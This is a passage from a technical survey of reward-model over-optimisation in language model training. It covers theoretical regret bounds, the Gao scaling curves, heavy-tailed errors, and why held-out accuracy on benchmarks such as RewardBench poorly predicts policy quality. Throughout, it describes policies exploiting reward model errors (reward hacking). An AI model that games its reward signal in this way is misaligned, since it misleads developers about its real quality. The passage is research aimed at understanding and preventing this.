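C = average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over responses y drawn from π

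A policy that picks at random from the best tenth of the starting model's responses has a coefficient of 10, and one that picks from the best thousandth has a coefficient of 1,000. A high value means that the starting model rarely produces what the policy produces, and so that the average error on the starting model's responses is a poor guide to the error on the policy's. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

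average error on the policy's responses ≤ √(C × ε²)

In the running example, suppose the reward model scores every bad response too high by 1 and all other responses correctly. Then ε² is 0.001. A policy that produces only bad responses has a coefficient of 1,000, so the formula gives √(1,000 × 0.001) = 1, which is exactly the reward model's error on that policy's responses.

Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence on coverage is unavoidable. For any method that samples and scores, and any achievable C of at least 16, some combination of reward model, gold reward and comparator with a coefficient of at most C produces a regret of at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). With a typical error of 0.01 and a C of 1,600, the regret can be 0.1, ten times the typical error. A low average error on the starting distribution is therefore compatible with high regret, even when the prompt is fixed, rewards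 are bounded and the tester has measured the error perfectly.

Best-of-n can do worse than this minimum. Its regret bound has one term that shrinks in proportion to C/n and another, √(n × ε²), that grows with n. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best choice of n, regret can be proportional to ε raised to the power 2/3. For an ε of 0.001, that is 0.01 before constants, ten times as large as ε. This is because increasing n gives the developer more good candidates but also makes the selection favour errors more strongly. They also found that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n with a public reward model first rose and eventually fell as n increased.

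Sriraman and Block dispute the earlier paper's choice of measure. Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error without changing which response it selects, and raters who only compare responses don't give numerical rewards. When they use pair error and win rate instead, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate suits a writing assistant whose worst answers are merely dull, but expected reward is the better measure if a few answers could do serious harm.

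On either measure, taking too many samples does harm, and the right number depends on an error that the developer doesn't know. Sriraman and Block therefore limit the strength of selection separately from the number of samples, n. Their variant picks at random from the top 1/M of the sampled responses, so it never raises any response's probability by more than a factor of M. With M = 32, at most 3.2% of selections in the running example would be bad, even with a million samples.

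### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like n. The factor e^(r/β) in the optimal policy grows exponentially as the penalty coefficient β shrinks. Suppose the bad response in the example makes up 0.1% of the starting model's responses and scores 1.5 higher than the others, which all have the same score. The optimal policy produces it 0.45% of the time when β is 1, 2.0% when β is 0.5, 64% when β is 0.2 and 99.97% when β is 0.1.

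A limit on the KL divergence itself does not cap the factor either. Suppose a policy raises the share of bad responses from q to a and otherwise keeps the starting model's proportions. The divergence is

KL = a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − q)]

With q at 0.001, a policy that is bad half the time has a KL divergence of 2.8. Best-of-43 has about the same divergence but picks a bad response only about 4% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little divergence.

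*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a regret bound for training with a KL penalty. The bound does not require the labelled responses to come from the starting model. It depends on a coverage factor and on the variance of the reward error on those responses. Because it uses the variance, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the bound. The coverage factor accounts for every policy on a path from the optimal policy for the learned reward to the optimal policy for the true reward. It is large, and possibly infinite, if any policy on the path often produces responses that are very rare among the labelled ones.

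*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of learner that work from a fixed dataset by the coverage they need. A greedy learner, which maximises the estimated reward, needs data with good coverage of every policy that training might reach. A pessimistic learner, which penalises responses whose reward is uncertain, needs good coverage only of the one good policy it aims to match, which is easier to guarantee. But setting the penalty requires an advance estimate of how badly the learner's class of reward models fits the truth, and the available worst-case estimate can be too crude to help.

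These results describe what an optimiser could do with the scores, but a training run learns only from the responses it samples, so it may never encounter an error that starts out extremely rare. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses this for policy gradient methods, which include PPO, and finds that some errors help. If a mediocre response correctly receives a middling reward, the policy can settle on it. The rewards in each batch then become nearly identical, and the policy may take arbitrarily long to find the best response. A reward model that mistakenly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this delay. Mistakenly giving a bad response a middling score can slow training severely without causing reward hacking. The harm from an error therefore depends on the order in which the policy samples the responses, as well as on the error's size and frequency.

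### Over-optimisation curves

Stiennon and colleagues measured the rise and fall in quality in 2020, well before most of this theory existed. They varied the amount of optimisation by changing the KL penalty, and had human raters judge the resulting summaries. As optimisation increased, the raters' preference for the summaries fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

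The same problem occurred when Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, an older, unlearned metric that measures word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models and at a substantially lower level. In separate tests, doubling the number of training comparisons raised a reward model's held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Those tests did not measure how much further a policy could safely optimise.

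Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to such curves in 2022 with their gold reward model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and let R be the gain in gold reward. They found

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a describes the initial benefit of optimisation and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. (Gao and colleagues call these coefficients α and β; this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the gain there. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1) and the later decline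 is more gradual.

The formulas are empirical fits, and the one for reinforcement learning must fail near the origin, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they later ran an experiment with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient *a* fitted reward models of all sizes, and only *b* fell as size increased. More data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but its effects on the coefficients were less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.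 Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold reward, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The rise and fall in gold reward both took much more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

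A stronger KL penalty made the policy stop at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. The effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

They also consider whether random noise could explain the curves. Suppose the score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gold reward then rises in proportion to the score, by a fraction equal to

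variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of gold reward, so gold reward keeps rising as the score does. This relationship cannot explain the observed declines, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. They associate b with this failure, so its decrease in larger reward models would be a sign of greater robustness.

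**Later tests of the formulas.** *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation still occurred, and a correction for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

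What the 2022 study lacked was a clear rule for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K, informed by M comparisons, can improve the average gold reward by at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The first limit arises because a policy close to the starting model cannot concentrate on the best responses. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data provide no information about the rest. The KL budget should therefore grow roughly with log(pM). Each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

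Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and choosing the best n for each reward model. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, since a 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only about 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve based on log M explained 99.0% and fitted the smallest model slightly better when the labels were noisy.

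The theory also leaves out the most damaging kind of error, a very high score for an unfamiliar response that doesn't deserve it. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues give it the best possible estimate of every reward. Responses without data then receive an average score, and excess optimisation has no benefit but does no harm. A real reward model can make the more damaging error, as in the 1-in-1,000 example, and the gold reward can then fall below its starting level.

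### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty works depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of gold reward and error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the errors make the scores heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the gold reward itself is not heavy-tailed, such a policy is no better than the starting model, because the two are almost the same.

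Optimisation can raise the average score by making extremely high scores slightly less rare. Suppose the starting model produces scores above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average score, at a divergence from the starting model of about 0.013. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million adds the same amount at a divergence of about 0.00003. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the equivalent changes each add about 1 to the average and require a divergence of about 1, so targeting higher scores does not reduce the divergence required.

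The conclusion reverses if gold reward and error are independent and both light-tailed. The optimal policy's average gold reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided gold reward itself has no upper limit. This result depends on independence. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of gold reward, but errors occur only when gold reward is between −1 and 1. If the error's variance in that range is 4, the highest scores come mostly from mediocre responses with large errors. As responses are selected for more extreme scores, their expected gold reward approaches zero, the average before selection.

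Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses generated by Llama 2 7B-chat were approximately normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would let a policy raise its average score much with only a small divergence. Using the best one for 1% of outputs would raise the average by less than 0.03 and require a divergence of about 13. However, the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and the distribution of scores is indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

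Light tails also don't explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, because quality should not fall when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice depend on quality, so that the features that produce the highest scores also make responses worse. The 1-in-1,000 example is an extreme case, in which the only error is on the worst responses. Optimisation finds that error even without a heavy tail if the penalty is weak enough or n is large enough.

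### When the harm stays bounded

An imperfect reward model does limited harm if its error is small on every possible response. Suppose that, apart from a constant for each prompt, every response's score is within δ of its gold reward. Replacing the gold reward with the score then changes any policy's average by at most δ. The policy that is best under the reward model can therefore fall short of the truly best policy by at most 2δ, because the reward model can overrate the first by up to δ and underrate the second by up to δ. This holds for any amount of optimisation, and also for the penalised objective if both policies face the same KL penalty. The running example lacks this guarantee because the reward model's error is zero on 99.9% of responses but large on the rest.

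The other safeguard is to optimise lightly, because a developer can achieve a modest improvement despite reward model errors that would prevent a larger one. In the example, a policy that picked at random from the truly best tenth of responses would have a win rate of 95%, and best-of-31 comes within about one percentage point of that. Matching a policy that picked from the best hundredth, which would have a win rate of 99.5%, would require many more samples, and bad responses would dominate the selections before that number was reached.

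The lower bounds prove only that bad cases exist. A reward model's largest errors might fall on responses that the policy trained against it never produces, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

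## Why accuracy on held-out pairs overstates robustness

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, and public rankings use the same measure. But optimisation produces responses outside the test set, and a reward model with good accuracy can still steer a policy towards bad responses. This can happen for several reasons, any of which can occur alone.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

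Accuracy on held-out pairs overstates robustness partly because the test pairs resemble the training pairs. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on UltraFeedback responses, on responses from their own policy, or on a mixture, with a gold reward model supplying the labels. On new prompts, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses correctly ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy.

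Part of this drop occurs because two responses from the same policy are hard to tell apart. Even a reward model trained only on the policy's responses got just 66.0% of those pairs right, so roughly 7 of the 17.5 points lost seem to come from unfamiliarity. This second reward model scored only 63.0% on UltraFeedback pairs. A developer who compared the two on UltraFeedback would have chosen the one worse at judging the policy's responses.

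Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of errors. Misranking two almost equally good answers counts the same as ranking a dangerous answer above a good one. A misranked pair also counts the same whether the reward model overrated the worse response by 0.1 points or by 5. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the worse response by about 1.1, while an error of 5 multiplies them by about 148.

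Average accuracy can hide failures on the pairs that most affect a policy. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, sorts its pairs by whether style helps or misleads. In easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in hard pairs the incorrect one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters, which got 88.9% of easy pairs right, 71.9% of normal ones and 42.1% of hard ones. Its average of 67.6% is well above chance, but it did worse than guessing on the hard pairs. A policy can easily learn to write more elaborately, which would make cases like the hard pairs more common in training than in the test. Mistakes on responses that the policy never writes lower accuracy without affecting the policy.

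Finally, accuracy gives no special weight to the responses with the highest scores, which are the ones that optimisation selects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a case in which the true quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model's scores have the same spread but may put the responses in the wrong order. If q(s) is the true quality of a response with score s, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a win rate of

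win rate = ∫ q(s) e^(s/β) ds / ∫ e^(s/β) ds

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is an average of true quality in which higher scores have exponentially more weight. With β at 0.1, the highest-scoring response has about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest.

The same thing happens in best-of-n sampling. Suppose one reward model ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half, and another does the opposite. Each makes a mistake only when both responses in a pair fall in its reversed half, so both have an accuracy of 75% on random pairs. Their win rates against the starting model are very different:

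| Samples (n) | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 94.1% |
| 256 | 50.4% | 99.6% |

If a reward model reverses the ranking of the better half of responses, it gives the highest score to a response of median quality, so heavy selection brings the win rate back to where it started. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking the top 10% of responses correctly is enough to come close to the best possible win rate at moderate KL divergence, even if the reward model misgrades the rest.

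That result assumes no misgraded response scores above the top group. It also assumes equally good responses get equal scores, which rules out shortcuts such as rewarding length. Real reward models can violate both assumptions. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a long answer with several steps of mathematical reasoning scored higher than 99.8% of all responses, although it never reached the correct answer and ignored the required format.

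Zhang and colleagues also tested the practical advice that follows from their analysis, using rubrics instead of a trained reward model. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a language model checks each response against them. They refined the criteria by having a language model identify what distinguished two responses, and compared the results of using two excellent responses with those of using two good ones. The excellent pair led to policies with win rates 3 to 4 percentage points higher on three sets of prompts, but only 0.3 points higher on a fourth.

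### Accuracy and policy regret

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each model then served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

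For prompts, they took RewardBench, then the most widely used public benchmark, and removed duplicates to leave 2,733. They used these prompts both to measure accuracy and to optimise policies, by best-of-n with 1,280 samples and by PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of regret compares two policies, one optimised for the substitute and one optimised directly for the gold reward:

share of gain kept = (gold reward of the first policy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward of the second policy − gold reward at the start)

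A value of 1 means that using the substitute caused no loss. Higher accuracy went with a larger share, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the policies by accuracy put them in the right order.) But reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret. The PPO figure is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of KL penalties with the same reward models, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a penalty coefficient of 0.05.

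Wen and colleagues then varied the test to see what would make it more predictive.

| Test | Correlation, best-of-n | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pairs written by the model being optimised | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy with two sampled responses per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy with five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Best rank measure with five responses | 0.68 | 0.69 |
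| Calibration error with five responses | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Taking the test responses from the model being optimised did not consistently help, and the quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n had a middle-ranked chosen response and a lower-ranked rejected one, while those for PPO had a high-ranking chosen response and a middle-ranked rejected one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively and so depends more on scoring high-ranking responses correctly, which fits the analysis by Zhang and colleagues.

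With a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt usually improved the prediction more than using more prompts did. This advantage shrank as the test grew, and it was less clear when the researchers instead fixed the number of noisy pairwise comparisons annotators would have to make. In that case, more responses per prompt helped for best-of-n, up to a point, but did not help significantly for PPO.

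The choice of prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. For best-of-n on mathematics, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the results, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of pair. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics. When GPT-4o reworded the test prompts and the prompts used for optimisation were left unchanged, the correlation for best-of-n changed little, but the one for PPO weakened steadily as the share of reworded prompts increased.

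**Random noise and its limits.** Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply in the case of independent normal noise that Gao and colleagues had considered, where each extra point of score brings a fixed fraction d of a point in gold reward. The reward model ranks a pair wrongly when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in gold reward and has the opposite sign. Wen and colleagues express the resulting accuracy as an integral and solve it numerically, but it simplifies to

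accuracy = 1 − (1/π) arctan(σ_noise / σ_gold)

where the two σ are the standard deviations of the noise and the gold reward. It follows that

d = cos²(π(1 − accuracy))

An accuracy of 90% gives a d of 0.90, 75% gives 0.50, and 60% gives only 0.10. If errors were of this kind, we could tell from accuracy alone how well optimisation works.

The best-of-n results followed this curve only loosely, with clear outliers. The gold reward hardly fell under heavy optimisation when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but when 15% of that model's training labels had been flipped, it fell noticeably for almost every substitute, including some of similar accuracy. Independent normal noise cannot account for such a fall, just as it cannot account for the fall in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

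The design may make accuracy look more predictive than it is. The ten reward models shared a base model and a set of responses, and differed mainly in how many random errors their labels contained. They probably shared many shortcuts, which would not show up as regret. In a further best-of-n test by Wen and colleagues, accuracy was much less predictive among reward models trained on different amounts of the data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

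### Policies rated by people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments instead of the gold model. They built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and checked which of its measures predicted how much people liked the policies trained with the reward models.

One part of the benchmark consists of 16,038 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The pairs cover 20 models and more than 121 languages, and come from the votes of 6,120 people. The other part has 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, taken from tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each prompt comes with 32 responses from the same language model. Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses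 were correct, because these are of little use for measuring how well a reward model chooses between responses.

The 32 responses can be used to draw a best-of-k curve. For each k from 1 to 32, the tester samples k responses, lets the reward model pick one and records how often the pick is correct. A perfect reward model's curve never falls, because it picks a correct response whenever the sample contains one, and larger samples are more likely to contain one. If a curve rises and then falls, the larger samples contain incorrect responses that the reward model overrates. Many of the reward models had such curves on the coding test. Some prominent models also did poorly there when given just one correct and one incorrect program. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward chose the correct one 49% of the time, and InternLM2-7B-Reward 44%.

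To measure the effect on policies, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Each one scored the same 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each model's scores to create a set of preference pairs, and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on these nine policies and three unmodified Llama models.

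The best of the nine policies was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the model they all started from. Four were rated between 1172 and 1176, slightly below the starting model but within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, came last. So ranking high on RewardBench did not ensure an improvement that users noticed.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. One possible explanation is that all nine models had been selected for high scores, leaving little real variation to detect. Another is that developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench, whose prompts and responses were public.

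Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the ratings best. Measures of whether the reward model ranked the 20 language models in the right order had almost no correlation with the ratings. The lowest accuracy across prompt categories predicted the ratings better than average accuracy did, with a correlation that peaked at 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain during training.

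Such a weakness can develop unnoticed. *VERA* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a language-model judge with 8 billion parameters fell from 81.4% to 50.4% on safety questions after it was adapted without a specific safety objective.

These correlations are based on only nine policies. For the overall correlation of 0.77 that Frick and colleagues report, a standard 95% confidence interval would be about 0.2 to 0.95, without adjusting for the number of measures they compared. They also used only one base model and trained it with DPO on a fixed set of its own responses, so the reward models never scored new responses from the policy as it changed during training. Frick and colleagues note that methods such as PPO, which score new responses, may depend more on resistance to over-optimisation, and that best-of-k curves might then be more informative.

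### Harder tests and different training setups

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to fix some of the older benchmark's weaknesses. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions that people had asked a chatbot and no earlier benchmark had used. Most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, but a section called Ties has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, a reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

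Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of this gap comes from the format, since RewardBench 2 requires a model to score the correct response above three incorrect ones instead of one. A model with an independent 90% chance of beating each incorrect response beats all three only 73% of the time. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) converted RewardBench 2 into pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1% as a judge, compared with 79.5% in the original format. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but they show that a lower score on a harder format need not mean a worse reward model.

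Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in the ranking by Malik and colleagues, at 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. The second-ranked model, at 82.1%, was still among the published results that *VERA* listed in October 2026. The language models in the ranking date from 2025, so it does not show how well the latest ones would judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

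Scores on RM-Bench are much closer to the ceiling. A version of the same Skywork model trained on more data scored 96.0% on average and 93.5% on the hard pairs. In response, the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* asked whether reward modelling was essentially solved. The audit by Fein and colleagues suggests it is not, since the Skywork-Llama-8B model they examined scores 92.8% on RM-Bench despite its biases against long and hedged answers.

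Malik and colleagues checked how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted results in use. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. This is strong, though the wide range of quality among the models makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

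With PPO the benchmark was much less useful, because its scores distinguished poor reward models from the rest but not adequate ones from good ones. The researchers trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the policy to around 60.

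Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse than this. They were built on a different model from the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The difference in base model lowered performance most. Even a small difference can matter, since Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tulu policy were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model. The drop persisted when the researchers changed the KL penalty, and other benchmarks did not predict it either. Best-of-16 may be less sensitive to these differences because all its responses come from the unchanged starting model, whereas PPO can move the policy towards responses that a mismatched reward model scores inaccurately. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own base model.

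Lai and colleagues found that two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored less than one percentage point apart on each of three benchmarks, including 87.9% against 88.5% on the paired version of RewardBench 2. They used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of its abilities, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

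The written reasons a reward model gives for its correct judgments can be unsound. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. On the paired RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to use bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

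The explanation is plausible, but two reward models are too few to establish it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini. A written reason also may not be what determined the choice.

### The case for accuracy

Even so, accuracy is a useful first test. It correlated positively with results in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in the best-of-n tests by Malik and colleagues, and, when measured on fresh human preferences, in the ratings that Frick and colleagues collected. It failed mainly when all the candidates were already fairly good, or when the policy and the reward model were mismatched. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RewardBench scores tracked the quality of the reward models overall, but a higher-scoring one did not always produce a better policy, and a model's vulnerability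 to reward hacking mattered more.

Measuring accuracy on a few thousand fixed pairs also takes far less computation than training a policy, so a developer can do it for every new version of a reward model. By contrast, the best-of-n experiment by Wen and colleagues required about 35 million sampled and scored responses, and Frick and colleagues had to train nine policies and collect thousands of votes to evaluate nine reward models.

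Better test data can make accuracy more informative. New prompts reduce the risk that developers have tuned to the test, harder pairs distinguish between good reward models, and results by category show weaknesses that an average hides. The pairs can also match the intended use more closely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

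Another approach is to change which errors count. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a harm-aware accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own responses. Training will generally not make such responses more likely. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

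The same experiment tested whether accuracy predicts poorly because it counts responses that the policy is unlikely to produce. Giving these responses less weight did not consistently improve the prediction, so they were not the main cause of the weak correlation, at least for these models and prompts.

### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be ineffective for training a policy. Policy gradient methods compare each response's score with the average for the prompt, then make responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the policy's usual responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the differences from the average are so small that the policy hardly changes, even if they are ranked correctly.

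Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Putting all reward models on a common scale does not always solve the problem, because a reward model can spread its scores widely over responses that the policy almost never generates and still give nearly equal scores to the common ones.

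For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is faster because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others. They also prove that the best reward model can differ from policy to policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but nearly equal scores to another's.

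Their experiments used the reward models described earlier, trained on different shares of the policy's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the differences between gold scores while preserving their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before training the policy.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
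|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the set included a reward model designed to be accurate but slow to raise the gold reward, and Razin and colleagues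 caution that the relationship can differ for other sets of models. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

Low variance can slow training even on familiar prompts and responses, and more representative preference pairs will not necessarily fix it. Poor generalisation is a separate problem that makes the policy learn the wrong thing. Low variance does not affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

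High variance does not protect against errors either, because it speeds up learning whether the scores are right or wrong. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increases in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise as much. In the earlier experiment, too, training with the imperfect reward models lost its lead over training with the gold reward in longer runs, as the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking.

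## Reworded inputs, new domains and different preferences

Reward models receive unfamiliar inputs from users as well as from the policy being trained. Users make typing errors, paste in stray links, ask about new subjects and want different things from one another. Nobody chose these inputs to fool a particular reward model, so its mistakes on them happen without any pressure from an optimiser.

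### Twenty-eight ways to alter a pair

For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the preference pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one names three kinds of animal.

Nine of the changes are controlled, meaning a fixed template produces them. Some add quotation marks around every text, extra spaces around punctuation or a random web address. Others encode the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten are naturalistic and imitate everyday noise through typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, machine translation into Spanish and back, or conversion to speech and back. The last nine target particular subjects, for example by adding misleading comments to code.

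The test compares rankings because some changes justify a different score. For example, wrapping a response in quotation marks makes it slightly worse. But wrapping both responses in the pair makes them worse by the same amount, so their order should stay the same.

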